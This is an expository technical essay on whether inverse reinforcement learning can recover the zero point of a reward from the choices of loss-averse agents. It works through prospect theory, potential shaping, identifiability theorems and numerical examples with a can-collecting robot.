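# Recovering the zero point of a reward from the behavior of loss-averse agents

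## Rewards, reference points and the question of the zero

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards, which are numerical scores for what happens to it. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out which rewards would explain its behavior. The observer can often recover which outcomes the agent prefers, and sometimes by how much, but the overall level of the rewards is harder to recover. An agent that gets 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one may act exactly like an agent that gets 101 and 100. In that case, the observer can't tell from the agent's behavior whether the bad outcome was worth nothing or a great deal.

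A loss-averse agent sorts outcomes into gains and losses around some level and weighs a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The pattern of its choices should therefore change around that level, and an observer who locates the change might have found the zero of the agent's rewards. Psychologists and economists have studied loss aversion in people since the 1970s, and more recently computer scientists have built it into artificial agents.

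### States, actions, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment then produces a reward and a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent picks actions by following a policy, which assigns each state either one action or a set of probabilities over actions.

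Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3. One policy the robot might follow is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low.

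Suppose the robot works a shift of four steps and gets the rewards 2, 1, −3 and 2. The return is their sum, which is 2. Researchers often discount the sum, multiplying each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 the same shift has a return of about 1.93. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. A standard agent follows the policy with the highest expected return, which is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes.

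An episode is a run of steps with a beginning and an end, like the shift. The shift has a fixed length because it always takes four steps. If it ended whenever the robot needed rescuing, its length would vary and depend partly on the robot's choices. Length matters when we add a constant to every reward, because a longer episode includes the constant more times.

### Inferring the reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), state the basic problem as finding the reward function that makes a given policy optimal in a known environment. There is never just one such function. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Rescaling all the rewards also leaves behavior unchanged. And two quite different rewards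 may make the same actions best in the one environment the observer watched.

Economists have worked on much the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and treat identification as the question of whether the map from an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor to its behavior has an inverse. A reward is "identified" if unlimited data of a stated kind, together with a stated model of the agent, leave only one reward possible. If two rewards produce the same policy, more observations of that policy will not distinguish them.

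A perfect fit can therefore be weak evidence that an observer has found the agent's reward. Rawat and Rust point out that when an agent chooses somewhat at random, an observer can always take the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward for that action. This reproduces the behavior exactly but in general is not the agent's reward. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that data from two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant. That constant is the offset c, an amount that could be added to every reward at once. Econometricians often resolve such ambiguities by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known. A wrong anchor doesn't visibly worsen the fit, but it can make predictions about changed circumstances inaccurate.

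### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. The standard model in economics was, and still is, expected utility. In its usual form, a person attaches a utility to each level of final wealth and takes the gamble with the highest average utility. Prospect theory instead assigns value to gains and losses from a reference point.

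In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In another, they imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer the same choice in final wealth, between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet most people took the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second. According to O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people disregarded the sum they already had and looked only at the changes.

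The core of the theory is a function that turns a gain or a loss into felt value. Its usual name is the value function, but reinforcement learning already uses that name for the expected return from a state, so "gain-loss function" is safer. For an outcome x and a reference point x₀, the common form is

v(x) = (x − x₀)^α  if x ≥ x₀

v(x) = −λ(x₀ − x)^β  if x < x₀

The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1 and bend the curve, so each extra unit of gain or loss adds less than the one before. This makes the agent cautious among gains and inclined to gamble among losses. The loss-aversion coefficient λ makes losses count for more. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual values as 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for both exponents. These values reproduce the majority choices above. A certain gain of 500 has a felt value of about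 237, while an even chance of 1,000 has one of about 218. For losses, both felt values are negative and the gamble has the higher one. The value of λ does not affect this result, since neither problem mixes gains with losses.

Many economists set both exponents to 1, which makes the function two straight lines that meet in a kink at the reference point, with slope 1 above it and slope λ below. In the curved version, the slope grows without limit as x approaches x₀ from either side, and if the exponents are equal, λ is the ratio of the slopes at equal distances from x₀. O'Donoghue and Sprenger remark that loss aversion was the part of the theory Kahneman and Tversky trusted least, and that Kahneman and Tversky's verbal account did not include a kink, although one of their figures suggested it. Most later work has assumed that there is a kink.

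If value is linear on each side of the reference point, and the reference point is present wealth, an agent offered a coin flip to win X or lose Y accepts if X is greater than λY.

Prospect theory's second component is probability weighting, which replaces each probability with a decision weight. People tend to overweight rare events and underweight likely ones. One formula that Lepel and Barakat list, due to Drazen Prelec, is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^η), with η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.5, a 1% chance counts as about 12%, and a 99% chance as about 90%. The later version of the theory, cumulative prospect theory, applies the weighting to the probability of an outcome at least as good as a given gain or at least as bad as a given loss, with separate weighting functions for gains and losses. Probability weighting can make people cautious even without loss aversion, which makes loss aversion harder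 to infer from their choices.

### One reward at a time, or the whole return

Kahneman and Tversky wrote about single gambles. An agent in a Markov decision process receives a sequence of rewards, so the modeler has to decide where in the sequence to apply the gain-loss function.

An anecdote from the economist Paul Samuelson shows how much this matters. In 1963 he described offering a lunch colleague a coin flip that would win him 200 dollars or lose him 100. The colleague declined, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets together. O'Donoghue and Sprenger work through the case of two flips. If value is linear on each side of zero, an agent refuses a single flip when λ is above 2. It accepts two flips pooled into one gamble (a quarter chance of losing 200, a half chance of winning 100, a quarter chance of winning 400) when λ is below 3. So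 at λ = 2.5 the agent refuses a single flip but accepts the pair, unless it evaluates the two flips separately, in which case it refuses both.

The two ways of accounting carry over to reinforcement learning. Under per-step loss aversion, the agent applies the gain-loss function to each reward and adds up the results. Under whole-return loss aversion, it adds up the rewards first and applies the function once, to the return. In the robot's shift, the rewards were 2, 1, −3 and 2. Suppose the gain-loss function is a straight line on each side of a reference point at 0, with λ = 2. Under per-step loss aversion, the rescue's −3 counts as −6 and the shift comes to −1. Under whole-return loss aversion, the return of 2 is a gain, so the rescue carries no extra penalty.

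Researchers have used both versions. He (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, used the simplest form of the per-step version, training a trading agent whose basic reward was the change in its portfolio's value and multiplying that reward by λ whenever it was negative. The trading results were poor, but they provide little evidence about loss aversion because the simulated prices were a random walk. Ramasubramanian and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021), replaced the expectation at every time step with the full prospect-theory evaluation, including probability weights. Prashanth and colleagues, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015), instead proposed defining the return first and then evaluating it, and Lepel and Barakat do the same.

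Convenience explains part of the split. Prashanth and Fu observe in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) that evaluating period by period preserves a Bellman equation, the recursive relation between a state's value and its successors' values that most algorithms rely on. Evaluating the whole return generally breaks this relation. A whole-return agent also has to remember how much reward it has received so far. According to *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), policies that depend only on the current state are sufficient for linear and exponential utilities of the return, but not in general for other utilities.

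For example, suppose an undiscounted episode has one step left, and the agent must choose between an even chance of −2 or +3 and a certain 0, again with λ = 2. A whole-return agent with a running total of 0 refuses the gamble, because it is worth −0.5 to the agent. With a running total of 5 it accepts, since both possible endings are gains and the gamble raises the average from 5 to 5.5. A per-step agent refuses in both cases. An observer who does not know which agent is acting could easily mistake the whole-return agent's acceptance for a lack of loss aversion.

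### Three meanings of "zero"

The word "zero" invites confusion here, because it can stand for any of three things.

The zero on a reward scale may be purely conventional, like the zero of the Celsius scale. O'Donoghue and Sprenger note that an expected-utility function is unique only up to an affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant gives a function that represents the same preferences. They also call it "really just a normalization" that the gain-loss function v equals 0 at the reference point, so even that zero is conventional.

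An agent's reference point is the boundary between the outcomes it treats as losses and those it treats as gains. This boundary is a feature of the agent, so relabeling the scale changes the number assigned to the boundary but not which outcomes fall on either side.

The level at which an outcome is neither good nor bad for the agent may differ from the boundary between gains and losses. If a taxi driver aims to earn 200 dollars a day and earns 180 on a slow day, the day is a loss relative to the target, but 180 dollars is still a good thing to have. Economists account for this by giving a person two kinds of utility, an intrinsic utility from what they get and a gain-loss utility from how it compares with the reference point. Finding an agent's boundary therefore does not settle whether that boundary should count as the true zero of its reward.

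### Can any behavior separate r from r + c?

Suppose an observer has found a reward function r that accounts for an agent's behavior. For every number c, the function r + c, which gives c more reward at every step, is also a candidate. The observer can distinguish r from r + c by behavior only if, in some environment or gamble they can arrange, an agent with reward r would act differently from an otherwise identical agent with reward r + c. If this is true for every nonzero c, behavior identifies the offset and therefore the zero point of the reward scale.

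The phrase "otherwise identical" leaves open whether the reference point shifts with the rewards. The gain-loss function depends only on the difference x − x₀, so if the reference point x₀ also rises by c, no choice changes. The shift can affect choices when the reference point stays fixed, for instance at 0 on the agent's own scale. An outcome that the observer has recorded as −c then lies exactly on the boundary between gains and losses, so finding that boundary gives c.

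The answer affects what the observer should expect next. Rawat and Rust stress that rewards which fit the same behavior equally well can imply different behavior once the environment changes, and the can-collecting robot shows how this could happen with an offset. Suppose the robot has per-step loss aversion with λ = 2 and its boundary at 0, and the observer has watched only the last step of shifts that ended on a high charge, where no reward was negative. The candidates r and r + 3 explain this record equally well. Suppose the robot then reaches the last step of a shift with a low charge. Searching will bring two cans with probability 0.7 and a flat battery, which requires a rescue, with probability 0.3. Under r, recharging has a reward of 0 and searching is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so the robot recharges. Under r + 3, a rescue scores 0 and is no longer a loss. Searching is then worth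 3.5 and recharging 3, so the robot searches.

The same difficulty arises with larger stakes. Suppose a person with λ = 2 accepts a coin flip to lose 40 dollars or win 45. They would have refused if the boundary were at their present wealth, so it must be elsewhere. If it is 50 dollars lower, the loss of 40 doesn't reach it, but the person will refuse a flip to lose 400 or win 450, because that loss goes well past the boundary. If it is 1,000 dollars lower, they will accept the larger flip too. An observer who has seen only the small flip cannot tell which choice to expect.

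## Why expected-return behavior hides the offset

An agent that maximizes expected return usually acts the same way under a reward r as under r + c, where c is a constant. Adding c changes the value of every option by the same amount, so the ranking of the options stays the same. The ranking can change if the agent can make its episode shorter or longer, because it can then choose how many times it collects c.

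### Fixed horizons and endless tasks

Suppose every episode lasts exactly H steps and there is no discounting. Adding c to each reward gives the return

G′ = (R₁ + c) + (R₂ + c) + … + (R_H + c) = G + Hc

The robot's four-step shift had rewards of 2, 1, −3 and 2, for a return of 2. With c = 3, the rewards become 5, 4, 0 and 5, and the return becomes 14. Every four-step shift gains 12 whatever the robot does, so the expected return of every policy rises by 12. The ranking of the policies and the gaps between them stay the same. Discounting makes the increase smaller, but it is still the same for every policy.

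If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the constants add up to

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Adding c = 3 to every reward with γ = 0.9 raises every return by c/(1 − γ) = 30. State values are expected returns, so they also rise by 30 in every state and under every policy. So does Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

If an agent always takes the best action, its choices reveal little about how much better that action is. Many models of behavior therefore include some randomness. A softmax agent with temperature τ takes action a with probability

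π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

When two actions are worth 2 and 1 and τ = 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time. It does the same when they are worth 32 and 31, because the extra 30 multiplies the numerator and denominator of the choice probability by the same factor. The observer can work out the difference between the two values from how often the agent takes the worse action. But as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out, the policy depends on the action values only through such differences, and c cancels out of all of them.

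In some models the agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly and accounts for it when planning. The value of a state is then V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Although this is not an average, adding k to every Q still adds exactly k to V. Adding c to every reward therefore raises every Q by c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ), as before, and has no effect on behavior.

Econometricians derive the same choice probabilities from an agent that maximizes exactly, but whose rewards include random shocks the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, notes that if these shocks don't average to zero, every action value shifts by the same constant and the policy doesn't change. So the observer also can't distinguish an offset in the rewards from a nonzero average in the shocks.

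### Potential shaping

The offset belongs to a larger family of changes that leave behavior alone. Ng and Russell, with Daishi Harada, studied this family in 1999. In potential shaping, we pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a run of steps almost everything cancels. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on, so each potential that enters with a plus sign leaves again one step later. The return of an endless run that starts in s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀) in total, whatever the agent does.

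For example, let the robot's potential be 10 when its charge is high and 0 when it is low, with γ = 0.9. Compared with r, r′ gives 1 less for a step that keeps the charge high, 10 less for a step from high to low, and 9 more for a step from low to high. Draining the battery and then recharging changes the return by −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. Keeping the charge high for two steps changes it by the same amount, −1 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.9. The robot therefore behaves identically under r and r′, even though the reward for recharging is 9 higher under r′.

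Adding a constant c to every reward is potential shaping with the same potential in every state. If Φ = k everywhere, shaping changes each reward by γk − k, which equals c when k = −c/(1 − γ). For c = 3 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −30, and every state value rises by 30, as before.

Without discounting, γ is 1, so a constant potential k adds γk − k = 0 to each reward. To add a constant c to every reward over a fixed horizon, the potential has to vary with time, which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) allows. A potential of −c times the number of steps left does this, because it rises by c at every step and reaches 0 at the end.

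### What one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given softmax policy, for agents that plan with the randomness bonus and rewards that depend on the state and the action. The observer can pick any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then reproduces the policy and makes v(s) the agent's value of each state:

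r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here E is the average over the states that may follow action a. When τ = 1, setting v to 0 gives the log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust warn about, and every other v fits just as well.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The can-collecting robot has two actions on a high charge and three on a low one, so the observer has five rewards to find. The action probabilities sum to 1 in each state, so the policy contains only three independent numbers, and two unknowns remain, one for each state.

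Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result from finite state and action sets to general ones, including continuous ones, with a finite horizon. They find that behavior determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to the rewards of events that never happen.

The robot's reward also depends on what follows the action, since a search on a low charge may or may not end in a rescue. For rewards of this kind, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that softmax choices leave potential shaping undetermined, along with any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. In the earlier example, searching earned 2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3, an average of 0.5. Rewards of 5 and −10 have the same average, so an agent that maximizes expected return treats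 the two searches alike, though a loss-averse agent may not. If the agent always takes a best action, its choices leave even more undetermined, including the scale of the rewards.

### More environments remove everything except the offset

Watching the same agent under different conditions can rule out many of these candidates. The shaped reward r′ above was built for γ = 0.9. If the robot's discount factor falls to 0.5, the potentials no longer cancel, and r′ equals r plus a shaping term that doesn't affect behavior and an extra 4 for every step that ends on a high charge. The extra 4 can change what the robot does, so the observer may be able to tell r′ from r. The reward r + 3 still produces the same behavior as r, because it raises every state's value by the same amount, now 6 instead of 30.

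The theorem by Cao and colleagues that Rawat and Rust cite makes this idea precise. Two softmax agents share a reward but differ in their discount factors, γ and γ̃, or in their transition probabilities. The formula above expresses the reward through a function v for one agent and a function ṽ for the other. Both expressions describe the same reward, so setting them equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. If the environments are different enough, these equations determine v and ṽ up to constants, and therefore the reward up to a constant.

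The equations can't determine a constant added to the reward, because raising v by k everywhere and ṽ by k(1 − γ)/(1 − γ̃) still satisfies all of them. More environments of this kind don't help, since r and r + c lead to the same behavior in each one. Cao and colleagues conclude that an observer can't determine the constant without directly seeing the agent's rewards or its value for at least one state.

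The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it also depends on the next state, changing the transition probabilities changes the expected reward too, so the two agents no longer have the same unknowns. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards can then fit the same behavior in one environment and be as far apart as their measure allows in another, even if the transitions differ in only one state. They prove a similar result for a change of discount factor. The offset causes neither failure, because it doesn't affect behavior in the new environment or the old one.

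A deadline can take the place of a second environment, because an agent with ten steps left faces a different problem from one with two. Building on Kim and colleagues (2021), Cao and colleagues show that changes in behavior as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant c. The reward must stay the same over time, the observer must know the reward for the final state, and the agent's possible paths must be varied enough. Knowing the final reward doesn't reveal c, because every path collects c the same number of times before the end.

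The same limit appears in games. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a follower who responds to another player's strategy with softmax choices. These choices reveal the follower's average reward for each action only up to a constant shift. Assuming that the reward is linear in known features doesn't determine the constant.

Econometricians knew about this problem before machine learning researchers studied it. Kang traces the characterization to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), who addressed the problem by setting the reward of the anchor action to 0 in every state. The agent's probability of taking that action, together with the transition probabilities and the discount factor, then determines every state value, and the other rewards can be calculated from there.

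The zero in this method is an assumption. If the econometrician gave the anchor a reward of 5 in every state, all the other rewards would come out 5 higher, and this offset wouldn't affect predictions. A wrong anchor spoils predictions only if its error varies from state to state, because the error then amounts to a potential that isn't constant.

### When the agent can end the episode

All these proofs require that the agent has no influence over how many times it collects c. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behavior, states that constant shifts are harmless only if the horizon is fixed or the modeler otherwise controls the length of episodes. If each road segment counts as a step, this condition fails when travelers choose between a short route and a long one.

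If a rescue ends the shift, the number of rewards depends on what the robot does, so adding an offset c to each reward can change which action is best. Suppose the robot has a low charge and two steps left. Searching earns 2 with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 it leads to a rescue, which earns −3 and ends the shift. Recharging earns 0. If the shift continues, the robot spends the last step waiting and earns 1. Without an offset, searching is worth 0.7 × (2 + 1) − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, and recharging is worth 1. The offset adds 1.7c to the expected return from searching and 2c to the return from recharging.

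| Offset | Value of searching | Value of recharging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 1.2 | 1 | Search |
| c = 3, nothing after a rescue | 6.3 | 7 | Recharge |
| c = 3, also for the step lost to a rescue | 7.2 | 7 | Search |

The robot switches to recharging once c exceeds 2/3, because the risk of losing a step then outweighs the gain from searching. A softmax robot responds to any nonzero c. At a temperature of 1, it searches 55% of the time without the offset and 33% of the time with c = 3. An observer who knew the temperature, and the rewards up to a constant, could calculate c from this frequency.

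The last row of the table shows that the calculation depends on whether c still applies after the episode ends. If c also applies to the step the robot loses, the robot collects c twice whichever action it takes, so it goes back to searching.

The same thing happens in endless tasks. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single state in which the agent can continue or stop. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the reward is −1 for each step of continuing and 0 after stopping. Continuing forever is worth −10, so the agent stops. If c = 2 is added only to the reward for continuing, continuing forever is worth 10 and the agent never stops. But if the agent also gets 2 for every step after it stops, stopping is worth 20, so it again chooses to stop.

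The offset also matters to designers. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* analyzes a training objective in which a constant that would be harmless under ordinary discounting becomes a penalty for staying alive once runs can end early.

Formal treatments usually set the reward after a task ends by definition. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives terminal states a reward of 0 and requires their potential to be 0 as well. The constant potential −c/(1 − γ) breaks this requirement, so adding c to every step before the end is not potential shaping in a task that can end. To make it potential shaping, the designer would have to add c/(1 − γ) instead of c to the final step, which makes up for every later c the agent would miss. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)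 cites a result by Grześ (2017) that ignoring the terminal-state requirement changes the solution a learning agent converges to.

Termination therefore works much like an anchor action. The observer assumes that the reward after termination is 0 and measures the other rewards against it. If the agent values each step after termination at 2, all the recovered rewards will be 2 too low.

Comparisons between fragments of behavior can reveal the offset in the same way if the fragments differ in length. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares fragments of any length, including an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the person's choices follow a softmax rule with a known temperature, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, including the offset. Even error-free comparisons reveal which steps have a reward of exactly 0, since a single step beats the empty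 fragment only if its reward is positive. If the person compares only complete, endless runs, the offset stays hidden because every run contains c equally often.

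## When loss aversion reveals the offset

Adding an offset c to every reward raises the value of every option equally for an agent that maximizes expected return over a fixed number of steps. For a loss-averse agent, the increases may be unequal because the offset can turn some losses into gains.

Whether an observer can infer the offset c from the agent's choices depends on what else the observer knows and on whether the agent applies its gain-loss function to each reward or to the whole return. The reference point is fixed throughout this section, since one that moves with the rewards can hide the offset again. Unless stated otherwise, the gain-loss function f consists of two straight lines, with slope 1 for gains and 2 for losses, and the observer knows this. Calculations without a named source are original to this section.

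### Only the distance from the reference point counts

An equal rise in the reward and the reference point changes no choice, because gains and losses stay the same:

(x + c) − (x₀ + c) = x − x₀

This holds for a gain-loss function of any shape.

Rees-Jones and Wang (2022) base an experimental test on this symmetry in *An Approach to Testing Reference Points*. People choose between two gambles, and the experimenter adds the same amount Δ to every payoff in both. How often people pick each gamble should then depend only on Δ − x₀, where x₀ is the reference point. For example, adding 5 dollars to every payoff has no effect on choices if the reference point also rises by 5 dollars. The experimenter independently varies Δ and a candidate for the reference point, such as a goal. If the choice frequencies depend on anything other than the difference between the two, the candidate is wrong.

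The symmetry also holds when people value money directly as well as caring about gains and losses, as in Rees-Jones and Wang's model, provided this direct value is roughly linear over the range of the payoffs. Adding Δ then raises the direct value of both gambles equally. If the gain-loss function is a single straight line, the reference point has no influence on choices.

For the offset, the symmetry sets an upper limit on what choices can reveal. Suppose the observer records rewards on a provisional scale and the agent's own rewards are c higher. A reference point at x₀ on the agent's scale then lies at

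z = x₀ − c

on the provisional scale. The choices depend on z, so they can't reveal x₀ and c separately. An offset of −2 with a reference point at 0 puts the boundary at z = 2, and so does an offset of 3 with a reference point at 5. To get c from z, the observer has to know x₀ from somewhere else. That may be easy for an artificial agent whose program compares each reward with 0, but a person's reference point doesn't come with a number on the person's own scale.

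Rees-Jones and Wang mention that their test can't distinguish two candidates for x₀ that always differ by the same amount. They make no assumption about how the choice frequency varies with Δ − x₀, so adding a constant to x₀ doesn't change the result. An observer who assumes a kink can do better, because the kink affects choices at one place on the scale.

### Per-step loss aversion can pass for a different reward

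Even if the observer knows that x₀ = 0, an agent with per-step loss aversion poses a problem, because it maximizes the expected sum of f(r) and is therefore equivalent to an ordinary agent with the reward f(r). Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that this equivalence holds for any function f of the individual rewards.

The limits on inferring an ordinary agent's reward therefore apply to f(r), and over a fixed horizon or in an endless task the observer can at best learn f(r) up to a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition under which one environment is enough to learn a reward up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state. The environment's transitions must ensure that every non-constant potential produces a shaping term that depends on more than the state. The result also applies to f(r), which depends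 only on the state if r does.

The leftover constant makes the reward harder to recover here than with an ordinary agent. Suppose one loss-averse agent has rewards of −1, 0 and 3 for three outcomes, with felt values of −2, 0 and 3. Another has rewards of 0, 2 and 5 for the same outcomes. None of these is a loss, so its felt values are also 0, 2 and 5, each 2 higher than the first agent's. The two agents therefore behave identically, even though their rewards differ by 1, 2 and 2 rather than by a constant. For example, both are indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.4 and the worst otherwise.

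The two rewards differ by 1, 2 and 2, so neither is the other plus an offset. A true offset does change behavior. With 1 added to each, the rewards −1, 0 and 3 become 0, 1 and 4, and the agent is then indifferent at a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.4. If the observer already knows that the reward is either r or r + 1, loss aversion settles which. But an observer who has to consider every possible reward gains nothing, because each constant k that could be added to f(r) corresponds to a reward of its own:

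| k | Felt values | Rewards | Gap from worst to middle | Gap from middle to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5, −3, 0 | −2.5, −1.5, 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | −2, 0, 3 | −1, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −1, 1, 4 | −0.5, 1, 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 5 | 0, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 |

Here the observer knows neither the gaps between the outcomes nor their level, whereas with an ordinary agent the observer would know the gaps. If the agent can influence the length of its episodes, its behavior may reveal the level of f(r), and an observer who knows f can then work out r. The information about the offset comes from the varying episode length, as it would with an ordinary agent.

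Chan and colleagues also simulated people with eight different biases in small random environments, where an observer who knew the bias inferred the reward from 64 candidates. Seven of the biases, at their best settings, made the inference more accurate than perfectly rational behavior did. The exception was the bias based on prospect theory, which used a logarithmic curve with a steeper branch for losses. This result is consistent with the equivalence between r and f(r), but it doesn't test whether loss aversion reveals the offset. Only three states had unknown rewards and all other rewards were 0, so the observer knew the zero from the start.

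A theorem in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) shows the same limit for an agent that applies a utility function at every stage instead of once at the end. Under certain technical conditions, the agent's behavior determines this function up to an affine transformation. The paper assumes that the utility of 0 is 0, so that zero doesn't have to come from the data.

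### Measuring the gaps some other way

The candidate rewards in the table have different gaps, so an observer who can measure the gaps independently can rule out most of the rewards. The observer can't get this measurement from the same agent's per-step choices, because those reflect the gaps in f(r) rather than in r. An experimenter who pays in money knows that 10 dollars is 6 more than 4, and can use this if the participant's reward is proportional to money apart from an offset. The designer of the can-collecting robot may know that two cans earn 1 more than one can.

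Suppose three outcomes have rewards 0, 4 and 10 on the provisional scale. The agent's own rewards are c higher, and the boundary between gains and losses lies at an unknown z. The observer offers a choice between 4 for certain and a gamble that gives 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and adjusts p until the agent is indifferent. At that point

p = [f(4 − z) − f(0 − z)] / [f(10 − z) − f(0 − z)]

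If z is 0 or lower, all three outcomes count as gains (or lie on the boundary) and p is 4/10. If z is 10 or higher, they all count as losses. Every gap in felt value is then twice as large, but the ratio is again 4/10. The answer changes only when the boundary falls between the outcomes:

p = (4 + z)/(10 + z)  for z from 0 to 4

p = 8/(10 + z)  for z from 4 to 10

As z rises from 0 to 4, the worst outcome becomes a larger loss and the agent demands better odds. Above 4, the sure outcome is also a loss, which makes the gamble more attractive again. The required probability therefore peaks at 8/14, or about 0.571, when z = 4.

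Most values of p in this range have two explanations. An agent indifferent at p = 0.5 could have its boundary at z = 2 or z = 6. If its reference point is 0 on its own scale, its rewards are −2, 2 and 8 when z = 2 (so c = −2), and −6, −2 and 4 when z = 6 (so c = −6). To decide between them, the observer can replace the sure 4 with a sure 3. The agent is then indifferent at p = 5/12 if z = 2 and at p = 3/8 if z = 6.

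| Boundary z | p that matches a sure 4 | p that matches a sure 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or lower | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| 10 or higher | 0.400 | 0.300 |

These two measurements determine z if it lies strictly between 0 and 10, because no two values of z in that range give the same pair of probabilities.

A simulation by Rees-Jones and Wang shows the same ambiguity in a different form. Their simulated person chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1, with Δ added to every payoff and random noise in the choice. With λ = 2 and no curvature, the person takes the gamble about 69% of the time when every payoff is a gain and 84% when every payoff is a loss. In between, the frequency traces a V, with its bottom at 50% where the sure payoff equals the reference point. The frequency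 is about 60% whether the sure payoff is 0.5 above the reference point or 0.5 below it. A single frequency can therefore fit two positions of the reference point, but an experimenter who tries many values of Δ can look for the bottom of the V. The bottom is at the reference point for any λ above 1, so the experimenter doesn't need to know λ in this design.

An observer learns little about where the boundary is from outcomes that all lie on one side of it. In the example with 0, 4 and 10, indifference at 0.4 is compatible with any z up to 0 and any z from 10 upward. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which it fits models to people's choices between lotteries and compares six rules for where their reference points lie. Under the rule that puts the reference point at 0, the available lotteries contain no losses, so λ drops out of the calculation. The study therefore counts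 three parameters for that rule and four for each of the others. The observer would have the same difficulty with any boundary below the lowest payoff.

Noisy choices can narrow down the offset a little. In Rees-Jones and Wang's simulation, the person takes the better option more reliably among losses than among gains, because the steeper slope for losses makes the difference between the options larger relative to the noise. An observer who knew the amount of noise could therefore tell whether the outcomes are gains or losses, but not how far they are from the boundary between the two.

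### Whole-return loss aversion supplies the gaps

When nothing in the environment is random, an agent with whole-return loss aversion picks the run with the highest return, because f is increasing and so preserves the order of returns. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for any strictly increasing utility of the return. So without risk, the agent ranks runs by the sum of r, whereas a per-step agent would rank them by the sum of f(r).

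According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), if two reward functions rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. Riskless choices that give a complete ranking can therefore determine the gaps between returns up to a common scale, without using f.

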